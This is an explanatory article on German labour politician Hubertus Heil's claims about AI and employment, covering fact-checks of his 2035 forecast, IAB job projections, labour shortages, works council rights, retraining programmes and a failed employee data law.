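# Hubertus Heil on AI, automation and the future of employment

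## Who is Hubertus Heil, and what does he say AI will do to jobs?

Hubertus Heil (born 1972) is a politician of Germany's Social Democratic Party (SPD). He was labour minister from March 2018 to May 2025, first under Chancellor Angela Merkel and then under Olaf Scholz. He has sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, since 1998 and has twice been his party's general secretary. The Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs (BMAS) drafts labour law and is responsible for pensions, unemployment insurance, basic income support and workplace safety. While Heil was minister, Germany introduced a minimum wage of 12 euros an hour and the Bürgergeld, basic income support that replaced the unpopular Hartz IV system. The BMAS has no general authority over AI, but its minister's expectations about AI matter in practice because the ministry drafts the law on what employers must discuss with staff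 before introducing a new system and shapes the funding of retraining.

Bärbel Bas, also of the SPD, took over the labour ministry in May 2025 and resigned in October 2026. Federal President Frank-Walter Steinmeier appointed Alexander Schweitzer to succeed her a day later, on 13 October, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Steinmeier ernennt Schweitzer zum Arbeitsminister* (2026). Schweitzer is a former premier of Rhineland-Palatinate and once ran its ministry for labour, social affairs, transformation and digitalisation. The most urgent issues he faced in Berlin were pension reform and the housing costs of people on basic support, rather than technology. Both are mentioned in *Neuer Minister Schweitzer* (2026), a profile in the SPD's newspaper, vorwärts.

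Heil got no post when the SPD filled its cabinet seats in 2025, and became an ordinary member of the foreign affairs committee. On 14 November 2026 he announced that he would stand for the party leadership at the SPD's congress in Bremen in January. The party usually has two leaders, a man and a woman, and Heil did not say whom he would like as co-leader, the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Heil tritt an* reported. His likely rival is Lars Klingbeil, the present leader, who is also vice-chancellor and finance minister. Heil has since continued his candidacy against the party leadership's wishes, and delegates may have to choose between rival candidates, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Heil bereit zu Kampfkandidatur um SPD-Vorsitz* (2026). In his letter to the party, Heil calls for clear concepts and new ideas. The journalist Tobias Schulze (2026), in *Hubertus Heil kandidiert für SPD-Vorsitz*,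 wondered whether Heil knows what he stands for.

Heil thinks AI will change nearly every job but won't end paid work. He wants employers to introduce it in ways that serve their staff, which the BMAS calls human-centred AI. He also thinks Germany has more reason to worry about a shortage of workers than about a shortage of jobs.

### Tasks, jobs and total employment

Whether he is right depends a good deal on whether one counts tasks, jobs or total employment. A task is a single piece of work, such as matching an incoming payment to an invoice. A job is a set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Total employment is the number of people in paid work across the economy.

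AI directly affects tasks, either by doing them or by helping people do them faster. The effect on a job also depends on the job's other tasks and on how much of the work customers want once it becomes cheaper. Total employment depends on further factors, including how many new jobs appear, whether people who lose their jobs find others, and how many people of working age the country has.

Economists use "exposure" to mean the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or assist with. A worker in a highly exposed job may get more done and keep the job, or may be displaced, which means losing the job because a machine or program now does the tasks. In public arguments about AI and work, people often infer displacement from exposure without any evidence that one will lead to the other.

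### The 2035 claim

Heil made his best-known statement about AI and jobs to the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel in April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. EUfactcheck, a fact-checking project of European journalism schools, translates it as "By 2035, there will be no job that is unrelated to AI." Heil explained in the interview that AI would reach every part of the working world, automating routine tasks in some places and assisting with complicated ones in others. In a later article for the Mittelstandsverbund, a business association, he wrote that AI had already arrived, citing platforms that match people with work and assistance systems in the skilled trades.

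A heating engineer who follows a diagnostic program's suggestion has a job related to AI in Heil's sense, although nobody would say that AI is taking the job over. His claim is about how many jobs will involve AI, and it is broad because even a slight connection counts.

Heil also cited 2035 in the Bundestag that same month, when he warned that Germany could be short of up to seven million workers by then if it did not use every available means. He took the figure from the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), and the speech appears in the government's bulletin (Bundesregierung, 2023). The Tagesspiegel sentence about AI was a forecast, but the left-wing weekly Jungle World reports a similar claim as an aim. According to the weekly, Heil wants every workplace to have AI in 2034, because AI can make work more humane and prevent accidents if people use it well. The weekly's own view is much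 darker. It describes some people rising into new AI occupations while others slide into insecure and badly paid work and governments look away.

Marie Hähnle of the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart examined the 2035 claim for EUfactcheck and rated it "mostly true". She traced it to two bodies inside the ministry, a think tank on the digital working world and the AI Observatory. Both use horizon scanning, which means collecting early signs of change and judging where they may lead. She asked for data behind the 2035 date, but neither the ministry nor the associated institutions supplied any. She concluded that the year is best read as a symbolic milestone.

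She also found a softer version in a BMAS newsletter, which forecasts "virtually no job in Germany that does not rely on AI" by the same year. "Virtually" allows for exceptions, but at least in English translation, "rely on" makes the claim stronger than the minister's, which was only that jobs would be related to AI. A gardener whose employer uses AI to plan the week's rounds has a job related to AI, but could easily do it without AI.

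"Mostly true" is an odd verdict on a forecast with nine years left to run, and it really measures plausibility. The outside evidence Hähnle gathered is largely about exposure to AI. She cites an analysis by OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, which found that about 80 percent of US workers are in occupations where generative AI could support at least a tenth of the tasks. That leaves a fifth of the workforce below a fairly low threshold. The analysis also describes what AI could do in American jobs, not when German employers will adopt it. This evidence strongly supports the claim that AI will touch most jobs, but gives weaker support to the claim that it will touch every job and almost none to the predicted date.

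One of her sources, the former technology executive Joseph Azar, expects AI to transform most jobs or make them obsolete by 2035, including work in customer support, graphic design and even surgical procedures. His forecast supports Heil's claim about 2035, which both optimists and pessimists can accept, but it conflicts with the rest of Heil's outlook because Heil tells people not to expect jobs to become obsolete.

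### What the claim leaves open

Heil also holds some version of the views that most jobs will change but survive and that total employment will not fall. Readers can easily take his sentence to claim both, but neither follows from AI's reach, as a single occupation can show.

According to EUfactcheck, AI could automate up to half of a bookkeeper's tasks. As a simplification, suppose this halves the hours the work takes, including the time people spend checking the output. At a firm with ten bookkeepers, AI would then affect all ten jobs. Heil's statement would be true whether the firm needed only five bookkeepers because its workload stayed the same, or all ten because cheaper bookkeeping doubled the workload.

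More generally, if AI saves a share *s* of the hours and the amount of work grows by a factor *d*, then the number of people the firm needs changes by the factor

*d* × (1 − *s*).

Employment in the occupation holds steady only if *d* is at least 1/(1 − *s*). If AI saves a tenth of the hours, the amount of work has to grow by 11 percent. If it saves half, the work has to double, and if it saves four fifths, the work has to grow fivefold. So as AI improves, it gets easier to defend the forecast that AI will touch every job, but harder to defend the forecast that jobs will survive. For bookkeeping a doubling seems unlikely, because a company needs its accounts done only once, however little they cost.

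AI affects nursing differently. Heil told the magazine Apotheken Umschau that AI could relieve nurses of paperwork and that human work would remain irreplaceable in care, according to the medical news report *Heil: „KI kann helfen, Pflegekräfte zu entlasten“*. AI saves a modest share of nurses' hours, and hospitals that cannot fill their posts need that time, so nurses benefit overall. The phrase "related to AI" covers both occupations without distinguishing between these effects.

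Hähnle does cite some evidence on whether occupations will survive. In a 2023 report, the IAB, the research arm of the Federal Employment Agency, found the greatest potential for automation in manufacturing and IT and much less in social work and health care. It also stressed that AI automates particular tasks within an occupation, never the whole of it. This supports Heil, but the report assessed the technology of 2023, and an occupation can survive with half as many workers, as in the example of the ten bookkeepers.

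Job losses at one firm don't necessarily reduce total employment. If the five bookkeepers the firm no longer needs find work elsewhere, their old jobs have gone but total employment hasn't changed. Whether Germany's vacancies suit people like them is a separate question. Jobs can also disappear without anyone being laid off. A firm might keep all its current staff, in altered jobs, but not replace those who retire. The staff would then see that Heil was right about jobs surviving, even as the number of jobs slowly fell.

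### How many people in Germany use AI at work?

The claim about reach is the easiest of the three to check against current figures, though they cannot show whether a forecast will come true. Around the start of 2024, interviewers telephoned a representative sample of about 20,000 working people in Germany and asked whether they used AI-based technologies at work, for instance to recognise and process speech, images or text. Among employees aged 67 or under, 20 percent said yes.

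AI use varied widely by type of work. Among people who mainly do analysis and other non-routine thinking, 29 percent used AI, as did 25 percent of those who mainly deal with other people. In manual work, the share was between 7 and 8 percent. It was 7.4 percent in routine mental work, where economists have traditionally put bookkeeping. Since AI could supposedly automate half of a bookkeeper's tasks, this shows how far use can lag behind exposure.

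A survey by the consulting firm PwC, which EUfactcheck also cites, produced higher numbers. Of 2,000 professionals aged 19 to 65, 38 percent used AI tools for tasks such as editing or translating text, and PwC put the share of German companies using AI at 45 percent. The two surveys covered different people and different questions, so the gap between 20 and 38 percent does not measure growth. People who use a translation program every day may also not think of it as AI unless prompted, which would lower the 20 percent figure.

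Both figures fall far short of all employees. Starting from 20 percent at the beginning of 2024, use would have to rise by about seven percentage points a year to reach everyone by 2035. That looks possible given how quickly the tools have spread since, but adoption is seldom steady, and most of the employees who don't yet use them are in manual and routine jobs, where adoption has been slowest.

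Bas has since made the forecast harder to meet by bringing the date forward. Olivia Logan reports in *How is the German gov't planning to regulate AI at work?* that Bas, speaking as labour minister at the re:publica conference in Berlin in 2026, said there would be no jobs in Germany that do not involve AI by 2030. Assuming steady growth again, use would have to rise by about thirteen percentage points a year. If "involve" means that the worker uses AI, this is a very bold prediction. If it is enough that AI helps with the employer's rota, payroll or choice of applicants, the prediction may come true on time, but we would then learn little from it about anyone's working day. Heil's wording is ambiguous in the same way.

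Bas then said that "AI is more likely to lead to job restructuring than job losses". She said this depends on training, and she wants 65 percent of adults between 25 and 64 to take part in some form of it every year by 2030.

The telephone survey supports her a little on restructuring. Employees who used AI were 13.8 percentage points more likely than others to face new tasks often, and 13.2 points more likely to often improve procedures or try something new. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex, firm size, type of work, skill level and several other factors. AI may make jobs more varied, or people in varied jobs may take up AI sooner. The survey can't be used to distinguish between these explanations because people were interviewed only once.

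The survey is even less informative about losses. Bas acknowledged that early American studies show people at the start of their careers losing out because of AI, but said this had not happened in Germany so far. A survey of people in work would miss such losses because it excludes beginners whom no firm hired.

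## Will labour shortages absorb the people whom AI displaces?

Heil's main reason for not fearing mass unemployment is that Germany's workforce is ageing, so he expects a shortage of workers rather than of jobs. He set out the argument most fully in the Bundestag on 27 April 2023, during a debate on making skilled immigration easier.

### From retirement to technology

In *Rede des Bundesministers für Arbeit und Soziales, Hubertus Heil, zum Fachkräfteeinwanderungsgesetz*, Heil (2023) described record employment of almost 46 million people as good news, but also as the reason employers in many fields were already desperate for staff. He said that the baby boomers, by which he meant people born before 1964, would start to retire from 2025. By 2035 up to seven million workers could be missing, and the shortage would hold back growth.

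The figure of seven million is a worst case that applied only if Germany failed to use every available means. Heil listed these as better pay, a training guarantee for the young, further training, more women in work and better access to jobs for people with severe disabilities. In the IAB's projections, ageing alone would reduce the number of available workers by about seven million by 2035, with no net migration and the same share of each age group in the labour force as before. The figure measures this fall, not the number of vacancies.

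Heil then said in the speech that Germany needed higher productivity and that "digitalisation, too, will help us close the gap". Even then, he said, the country's own potential would not be enough, so it also needed skilled immigrants.

Heil has reasoned in the same way about AI, though he did not mention it by name that day. He told Apotheken Umschau that AI could realistically ease the staff shortage in nursing, and that new technology could make the work more human again. In July 2024 he visited Cyber Valley, an AI and robotics research centre in Tübingen, and said that AI could "increase productivity and reduce the workload of employees" (Cyber Valley, 2024). He also talked to specialists from abroad there about their experiences in Germany and about the latest changes to the immigration law.

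Heil insists on both AI and immigration, which suggests that he expects AI to close only a modest part of the gap. If AI could do the work of several million people, the economic case for his immigration law would be much weaker. Stephan Stracke, then labour spokesman for the conservative opposition, drew a different conclusion from the same shortage. In a profile in the same issue of the Bundestag's weekly, Das Parlament, as *Fachkräfte gesucht*, he argued that Germany should first make full use of its potential at home, and he named AI as one of the remedies.

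Researchers at the IAB agree with Heil on this point. Michael Stops told a conference in Amberg that technology alone cannot make up for shortages of skilled workers (slides for Stops 2025, *Auswirkungen von KI auf den Arbeitsmarkt*). Some of his colleagues say one reason is that firms rarely automate everything they could.

### One gap, several ways to fill it

Heil has argued directly that AI can do work for which employers can't find people. He did not say in the speech that people who lose their jobs to AI can move into vacancies, though his argument is easily taken to imply it. The closest he came was to promise further training so that today's employees could do tomorrow's work.

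Both claims rely on the same unfilled jobs. Suppose a hospital needs 100 nurses and has 90. If AI saves a tenth of the hours, the 90 can do all the work. Nobody loses a job and the nurses get some relief, which is what Heil has in mind. But a bank clerk thinking of retraining as a nurse now has ten fewer openings to apply for. If AI saves a fifth of the hours, the hospital needs only 80 nurses and has ten too many. Nursing is probably a long way from that point, because an ageing country needs more care every year, but other occupations may be closer.

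The same holds for the whole country. Let *G* be the number of missing workers. Suppose that *P* more residents join the workforce, that *M* immigrants do, and that AI does the work of *A* people in posts that would otherwise stay empty. The remaining openings can absorb *D* displaced workers only if

*D* ≤ *G* − *P* − *M* − *A*.

Heil wants *P*, *M* and *A* all to be large. If the gap were seven million and none of his remedies were applied, there would be more than enough openings for 800,000 displaced workers. But if participation added 2.5 million people, immigration added 3 million and AI did the work of 1 million, only 500,000 openings would remain for them. These numbers are invented, but in general, the better Heil's programme works, the fewer openings remain for people who lose their jobs.

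A good reply is that the amount of work in an economy isn't fixed. Immigrants spend their wages in Germany, and customers spend what AI saves them, so *G* would grow as Germany filled it. This is a reason to expect displaced workers to find jobs, but it depends on growth. It would apply equally to a country with a young population, and the retirement of the baby boomers adds little to it.

### What the forecasts count

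*Künstliche Intelligenz* (Zika, Hassemer and colleagues, 2025), an IAB study, estimates in detail how many jobs AI might eliminate. It models the German economy over 15 years under two scenarios. The reference scenario continues existing trends, including ageing and ordinary digitalisation. The AI scenario uses the same model and changes only the assumptions about AI, so any difference between the results comes from those assumptions.

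They expected 43 of 63 industries to adopt AI, at varying speeds. In the industries that adopt it fastest, labour productivity rises by 20 percent over the 15 years, firms save 15 percent on materials, and new products and services raise demand by up to 25 percent. These effects are smaller in slower industries, and productivity across the economy ends up 10 percent higher. Firms also invest almost 200 billion euros in data centres for AI.

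After 15 years, the AI scenario lacks about 790,000 jobs that exist in the reference scenario but has about 790,000 others. In the first year, it has about 50,000 more jobs overall, because people have to build the infrastructure and prepare the data. It has almost 100,000 fewer by the fifth year and about 80,000 fewer by the tenth, before new business models make up the difference.

Andrea Nahles, head of the Federal Employment Agency and a former labour minister, gave nearly the same figures to the business newspaper Handelsblatt in November 2026. She expected AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs in 15 years and create a similar number, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Almanya’da yapay zekanın 15 yılda 800 bin işi değiştirmesi bekleniyor*. The IAB belongs to her agency, so she was very probably rounding its result. Her statement shows that the agency stands by the forecast, but it shouldn't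 count as separate evidence.

The 800,000 figure is about 11 percent of the seven million, or one displaced worker for almost nine missing ones. The annual ratio is similar, since 800,000 jobs over 15 years is about 53,000 a year, while Nahles says that Germany loses a net 500,000 workers a year through demographic change. On these figures, Heil is right by a wide margin, even before counting the new jobs.

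The 800,000 in this sum depends heavily on what Zika and colleagues assumed. They write that past experience guided them, since firms seldom automate everything they could and total employment has often risen despite new technology. This is reasonable, because German occupations with many automatable tasks have so far tended to grow more slowly than others rather than shrink. But it means that the even balance is partly an assumption of the scenario, not a finding. They also warn that employment would turn out much worse if German firms failed to develop the new business models.

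A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on the assumed productivity gain. Output in the AI scenario is 11.3 percent higher than in the reference scenario and productivity 10 percent higher, so the economy needs 1.113 / 1.10, or about 1.01 times as many workers, which is practically no change. If productivity rose by 30 percent and output still by 11.3 percent, it would need only 0.86 times as many. With 46 million people in work in 2023, that would mean a loss of more than six million jobs, nearly the whole of Heil's gap. Output would surely rise further if productivity did, so the real loss would be smaller. Still, a 10 percent gain over 15 years is only about 0.6 percent a year, which was a cautious assumption in 2025 and looks more cautious now.

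The figure of seven million requires at least as much caution. In the reference scenario, which continues actual trends, 4.0 million jobs disappear between 2023 and 2040 and 3.1 million appear. That leaves 0.9 million fewer people in work, mainly because the supply of labour shrinks. Much of the shortage therefore never turns into vacancies. A bakery that has looked for a baker for three years may close, and then nobody can apply for the job. According to Das Parlament, Germany had only about two million vacancies even in the record year of 2022.

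### Moving from a lost job to a vacant one

Dividing 800,000 by seven million treats workers as interchangeable. The journalist Margaret Heckel illustrated the problem in a 2023 guest column for Das Parlament. About 2.5 million young adults in Germany had no vocational qualification, while employment offices reported a gap of 630,000 skilled workers. If a quarter of those young people trained for the right occupations, the gap would almost close. Heckel added that such arithmetic unfortunately helps very little, because the people and the vacancies had existed side by side for years.

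People who lose their jobs to AI will be better qualified than that group, but this may not make the move easier. German statistics sort jobs into four levels of difficulty: helpers, skilled workers, specialists and experts. In an earlier scenario about digitalisation without AI, demand fell for helpers and skilled workers and rose for specialists and experts. Zika and colleagues find the reverse for AI, with specialists losing most in the medium term and experts in the long term, while helpers and skilled workers are less affected. Nahles likewise named business services and analysts in banks and insurance companies as the hardest hit, and called the skilled trades and less qualified work more robust.

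A 50-year-old insurance analyst could retrain as an electrician or a nurse, but it would take years and might well mean a lower income. Zika and colleagues also think it possible that highly qualified people are especially well placed to take on new kinds of expert work. Which path is more common will affect wages a good deal but total employment hardly at all.

The industries don't match well either. After 15 years, AI has added about 110,000 jobs in IT and information services and removed about 120,000 in business services, which include typing services and call centres. Hotels, restaurants and shops also gain jobs, because a richer population spends more. A former call-centre worker is more likely to find work in a restaurant than in a data centre, but a restaurant job in Munich is little use to someone whose family lives in Schwerin.

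Wages are also evidence of whether a shortage exists, because employers usually have to pay more where workers are scarce. Yet *KI drückt die Löhne* (Pappelbaum, 2026) reports that many German firms that already use AI expect it to push wages down within five years, especially for people with little experience. Those firms evidently don't expect to compete hard for beginners. In 2023 Susanne Ferschl, then deputy leader of the Left Party's parliamentary group, said the shortage was smaller than employers liked to claim and warned that immigrants would end up in insecure work. Her objection would be less convincing for nurses than for office staff.

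The 790,000 figure also understates how many people would have to change jobs. Zika and colleagues divided the labour market into 41,472 combinations of industry, skill level and occupation, and counted jobs as lost only where a combination shrank overall. If one engineering firm dismisses a draughtsman and another hires one, the two cancel out, which assumes that the person who lost the first job can take the second. The researchers have also not yet included assumptions about AI's effects on particular occupations, and expect that doing so would make the shifts larger.

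Labour shortages may also come too late to help people who lose their jobs to AI soon. Nahles thinks the lack of skilled workers will be Germany's biggest problem in five years, but for now she is more worried about unemployment, which has risen by 580,000 since 2022. Firms are waiting for orders before they hire, and she doesn't expect the labour market to recover before the summer of 2027, according to 24 Horas' *Alemania prevé perder 800.000 empleos por la inteligencia artificial* (2026). Someone whom AI displaces this winter will be looking for work in that market.

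### The dispute in 2026

The government's own statements about this differ. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, has warned that AI could cost large numbers of jobs and make it harder for young people to start a career. The government's official position in August 2026, however, was that it saw no systematic job cuts because of AI and no deliberate hiring freeze. It considered fears of AI unemployment unfounded and was relying on training, according to heise online's *KI am Arbeitsplatz* (2026). By November the government and the Federal Employment Agency were contradicting the warnings of mass job losses and emphasising the opportunities, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Regierung und BA sehen Job-Chancen durch KI* (2026) reported.

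The Bundestag's *Folgen von KI für den Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) reports that the government also concedes it is hard to separate AI's effects from those of the weak economy, ageing, decarbonisation and digitalisation in general. This is true, but it undermines the claim that the fears are unfounded. If nobody can tell how many of the additional 580,000 unemployed are out of work because of AI, the government can't know that the number is negligible, and its critics can't cite the rise as proof that AI is destroying jobs.

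It may be too early to tell. In 2025 only 24 percent of German firms used generative AI, 9 percent planned to, and 67 percent had no plans to, according to IWH's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). Works councils, which employees elect to represent them, have seen no abrupt change so far, and 12.5 percent of them say that AI creates new jobs. But Böckler Impuls' *Noch kein abrupter Wandel der Arbeitswelt* (2026), which reports the survey, adds that new technology often brings extra work at first and job cuts later. The IAB's AI scenario similarly shows a gain in the first year and a loss by the fifth.

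The evidence is most worrying for beginners. In a reply to the Greens, the government, like Bas, said that Germany had not seen the American job losses among young people. It said that similar IAB research had found no significant decline in their employment, according to heise online's *Federal Government*. The IAB's *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen*, however, finds a small but growing negative link between exposure to AI and employment among young workers, though no general slump in highly exposed occupations. Comparing occupations by exposure is more informative than looking at total unemployment, because a weak economy hurts exposed and unexposed occupations alike, if not always equally.

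Reports from employers also suggest this. Merten (2026) writes in *Derzeit tappen viele Organisationen in die Effizienzfalle* that more and more firms prefer investing in AI to creating junior positions. AI can increasingly look up figures, prepare presentations and take minutes, which used to be work for newcomers. Nahles says that the number of apprenticeship places also fell this year, while the number of applicants rose.

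An ageing workforce doesn't protect young people from losing job opportunities to AI, and may even make the problem worse. The more people retire from a bank each year, the more jobs it can cut without dismissing anyone, and the graduates it would otherwise have hired lose out.

If many firms do this, they will also make the later shortage worse, because people need to start as beginners to become the experienced specialists of 2035. The organisational researcher Hans Rusinek, whom Merten interviewed, wants firms to redesign entry-level jobs so that newcomers help with the thinking from the start instead of just doing the groundwork.

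## What does Heil mean by human-centred AI?

Heil's call for human-centred AI, like Rusinek's proposal, assumes that firms can choose how AI changes a job. He put the idea most simply when he was minister, on a summer tour visit to TU Dortmund University and the Fraunhofer Institute for Material Flow and Logistics (IML), which develops robots and software for warehouses. "Our goal is for AI to serve humans, not vice versa," he said, according to Fraunhofer IML's *AI – A curse or a blessing for the working world?*. TU Dortmund University gives the date as Tuesday, 11 July. The year must be 2023, because Heil also talked about ChatGPT, and 11 July has fallen on a Tuesday only once since its release.

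Heil wanted his ministry to look worldwide for good examples of AI that develops workers' skills and protects their self-determination, safety and health. These aims can conflict. At the Dortmund institute where Heil tried on an exoskeleton, a frame that takes strain off the back during lifting, researchers also use AI to record posture, movement and fatigue in real time, which helps them improve ergonomics. A supervisor could use the same recordings to see which workers slow down after lunch. The AI would then protect workers' health but reduce their self-determination, and Heil did not say which should come first.

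Job security is not among the four aims, but the services union ver.di includes it in its ethical guidelines on AI, which are listed in *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) als Herausforderung für die Mitbestimmung* (Müller, 2023). If the bookkeeping firm dismisses five of its ten staff, the other five may well end up with safer and more interesting jobs. Whether this is human-centred AI depends on whether it should also serve the five who were dismissed.

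In December 2020, Heil wrote a foreword to a study by Fregin, Levels and colleagues (2020), which ver.di and the technology company IBM had commissioned. In it he named job loss, loss of control and discrimination as common worries about AI, and said that technological change must also become social progress. But the study itself deliberately looked at how AI affects work inside companies, not at how many workers it replaces.

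### The AI Observatory

The BMAS set up the AI Observatory in March 2020 to find out how AI affects work and society. It develops indicators, commissions research and brings experts together, according to *Germany's human-centred approach to AI is inclusive, evidence-based and capacity-building*, an article on the OECD's AI website. It has no power to inspect companies or ban AI systems.

Its 2022 paper, *Arbeiten mit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, is the fullest account of what the ministry's phrase requires. It summarises the results of six workshops with more than 80 people from research, companies, unions and civil society. According to this summary, developers should start from the problem users want to solve, rather than from what the technology can do, and should involve those users early. People should be able to understand the system, oversee it and make the final decision. Peters, Dicks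 and colleagues write that, in practice, many firms still choose the technology first and involve staff only when they introduce it.

Peters and colleagues say that firms can realise AI's economic potential only if they put people at the centre. But they admit that fairness, data protection and human oversight can conflict with that potential, especially under global competition. Both may be true, for instance if participation takes time now but spares the firm an unusable system later. However, a firm that sees only the lost time has little reason to follow the paper, which is not binding.

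The ministry has also paid for its Hubs for Tomorrow, which advise small and medium-sized firms on introducing AI together with their staff, and for projects in which companies test ways of doing so. In one of these projects, KIDD, a panel of up to 15 people with different backgrounds checks an AI system for discrimination. In slides, Müller credits such panels with finding about 80 percent of a system's problems, though it is hard to see how anyone could know the total number.

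### Works councils and outside experts

The works council reform, in force since 18 June 2021, strengthened works councils' right to bring in outside experts on AI. A works council may hire an expert at the employer's expense, but it normally has to show that it needs one and use the company's own specialists first. For AI, the law now treats an expert as necessary, and the employer can't dispute this, as teaching material from Ruhr-Universität Bochum explains. Both sides still have to agree on details such as who the expert is and what the work will cost.

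Müller objects that the reform did little more than this. An expert can tell the works council what a program does, but the council gains no new right to reject it. ver.di wants a binding right of co-determination over the whole process, from planning to later changes. The DGB (2021), the umbrella organisation of German unions, called the bill a first step but said the cabinet had weakened the ministry's original draft. Some of the reform's limits may therefore reflect what Heil could get past his conservative coalition partners rather than what he wanted.

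The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Review of Germany* (2024) found that unions and employers' organisations both often lack AI expertise, which supports Heil's decision to make experts easier to obtain. But the unions interviewed for it expected disputes over whether a program counts as AI. They also said employers prefer in-house experts, who are cheaper and quicker. The DGB's proposal to let works councils decide alone when to call in an expert, on any subject, would avoid both disputes.

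Employers dislike the reform for other reasons. In *Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz (BRMG)* (2021), the Bavarian retailers' association Handelsverband Bayern complained of legal uncertainty. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, argues that the older co-determination rules already cover AI. Bitkom is largely right about software that can monitor staff.

### Training

Heil mainly offers training to people whose tasks disappear. Under two laws from his time as minister, the Qualification Opportunities Act and the Work of Tomorrow Act, the Federal Employment Agency can pay part of the cost of a course and part of an employee's wages during it. Since April 2024, a benefit called Qualifizierungsgeld has also been available for firms where structural change affects a large share of the staff. It replaces 60 percent of the net pay that employees lose while they retrain for work at the same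 company, or 67 percent if they have children. The employer pays for the course and usually needs an agreement with the works council or a union.

Works councils have less power over training in general. In its bill for the 2021 reform, the Bundesregierung (2021) said their rights were too weak when they tried to agree on specific courses with employers. Since the reform, either side has been able to call in a conciliation board, but the board can only mediate.

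The OECD found that the system needed updating. In a 2022 survey, 48 percent of German employers named a lack of skills as a barrier to adopting AI, second only to American employers at 49 percent. Yet German employers offered relatively little AI training. Revising the official rules for an occupation often takes one to two years, although the wording is usually general enough for firms to add AI on their own. The OECD recommends shorter courses that adults can combine, instead of long ones that lead to a full qualification.

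It also found that people with few qualifications or low incomes take part in training much less than others. This is a serious weakness, but perhaps a less serious one for AI than for earlier technology, since Zika and colleagues expect specialists and experts to lose the most jobs. But short courses won't be enough for people who move into nursing, because nursing requires a full qualification.

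### The employee data law

In May 2023 Heil and Nancy Faeser, then interior minister, announced a law on employees' data. It would have limited employers' use of AI to find out about people's health, whereabouts or political views (Logan, 2023, *New German law will curb discriminatory AI practices at work*). Hiring programs would have had to meet scientific standards and consider only qualities relevant to the job.

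The ministers promised a draft for that summer, but the one that became public dates from 8 October 2024. The two ministries' *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung eines fairen Umgangs mit Beschäftigtendaten* (2024) would have required employers using AI to tell their staff. It would also have banned software that reads employees' emotions or uses their messages to assess their relationships with colleagues. The coalition collapsed about four weeks later, before the cabinet had adopted the bill.

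The law never came into force. German politicians have discussed such a law since the mid-1980s without passing one, according to SKW Schwarz's *Draft of an Employee Data Protection Act* (2024). In May 2026 the Bavarian business association vbw still listed preventing an employee data law among its lobbying aims, in *Verhinderung eines eigenständigen Beschäftigtendatenschutzgesetzes*. In August, *KI-Nutzung am Arbeitsplatz und was Sie arbeitsrechtlich beachten müssen*, a guide for businesses, stated that Germany had no specific labour-law rules on using AI. This overlooks the works council reform but is otherwise correct. Heil called for rules on AI again in November 2026, but he no longer heads a ministry that could draft them.

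Employers' objections to the draft were about paperwork and flexibility. Bitkom (2025) warned that firms might no longer be able to use data on the basis of their "legitimate interest", as EU law allows. The draft did recognise such interests, but it would have required the employer's interests to outweigh the employee's, whereas EU law lets an employer use the data unless the employee's interests outweigh its own. If the interests were equal, the draft would therefore have favoured the employee.

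The ministries put the cost to business at about 4 million euros a year, plus a one-off 3.5 million. The annual cost is less than nine cents for each person in work. But the estimate covers only the duty to provide information and leaves out legal advice and delayed projects, so it doesn't fully answer the employers' objections. Bitkom itself, in its later lobbying entry *Einführung eines Beschäftigtendatengesetzes* (2025), welcomed the legal clarity the draft would have brought.

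For now, employers and courts have to rely on a general section of the Federal Data Protection Act. The European Court of Justice cast doubt on that section in March 2023, when it ruled on an almost identical provision in the state of Hesse. In *Datenmissbrauch am Arbeitsplatz könnte bald schwerer aufzudecken sein*, Turki (2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which finds that the European Commission's planned changes to EU law, the Digital Omnibus, would reduce employees' data rights.

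### An example: hiring and shift-planning software

Suppose a parcel company with 300 employees and a works council wants to buy one program to rank applicants and another to plan shifts. Under the Works Constitution Act, the company has to tell the works council about its plans to use AI and discuss the consequences early enough to consider the council's suggestions. The council can't stop the purchase at this stage, but it can insist on an expert if the programs are AI. If the shift planner only follows fixed rules, the company can refer the council to the in-house IT department first.

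The works council has the most power over the shift planner. It has an equal say on when shifts begin and end, and on technology that monitors behaviour or performance. Since a Federal Labour Court ruling in 1984, such technology has included any software that can be used for monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. BVAU, an association of company labour lawyers, wants to end this broad reading because firms have to deal with so many new programs and updates.

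The company can't use the planner until both sides agree. If they don't, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. The works council might win two weeks' notice of shifts and a ban on using the data to compare drivers' speed. It is unlikely to block the planner permanently, because the board also has to consider the company's interests.

The criteria for ranking applicants need the works council's consent too, and the 2021 reform made clear that this applies even when AI draws them up. The council could insist, for example, that the program ignore gaps in a CV. But it represents the staff, so a rejected applicant has to rely on data protection law. She can ask what data the company holds about her, and EU law restricts decisions that software makes alone. The company may reply that a manager read the ranking and made the decision. The European Court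 of Justice weakened this defence in December 2023, when it ruled that a score can itself count as the decision if people rely on it heavily.

Heil and Faeser's draft would have given her more rights. It counted applicants as employees and included rights to information about profiling (using software to assess a person) and to have the resulting decision explained and reviewed.

A year later, the company needs only two people to plan shifts instead of five. Before dismissing the other three, it has to hear the works council and check whether these employees could fill a vacancy, if necessary after reasonable training. If there is no suitable vacancy, it can dismiss them even if the works council objects.

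At a company without a works council, staff would have only the data rights and the ordinary protection against dismissal. Employees can elect a council wherever at least five people work, but fewer than half of private-sector employees have one.

### Can participation save jobs?

These rights mainly affect how people do the remaining work, but they can also affect the number of jobs indirectly. In the bookkeepers' formula, *d* × (1 − *s*), the share of hours saved, *s*, falls if a works council insists that a person check every shift plan. The growth in work, *d*, rises if the staff's knowledge improves the service and brings in customers.

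Working hours matter as well. If each person's hours fall to a share *h* of what they were, the factor becomes

*d* × (1 − *s*) / *h*.

If AI saves a tenth of the hours and the company cuts the working week from 40 hours to 36, it needs as many people as before, even with no additional work. According to Müller, ver.di has proposed shorter hours for this reason. At the same monthly pay, however, the hourly wage rises by 11 percent, so the staff receive the whole saving. A works council can't impose such a deal, because employment contracts and collective agreements with unions set the length of the working week.

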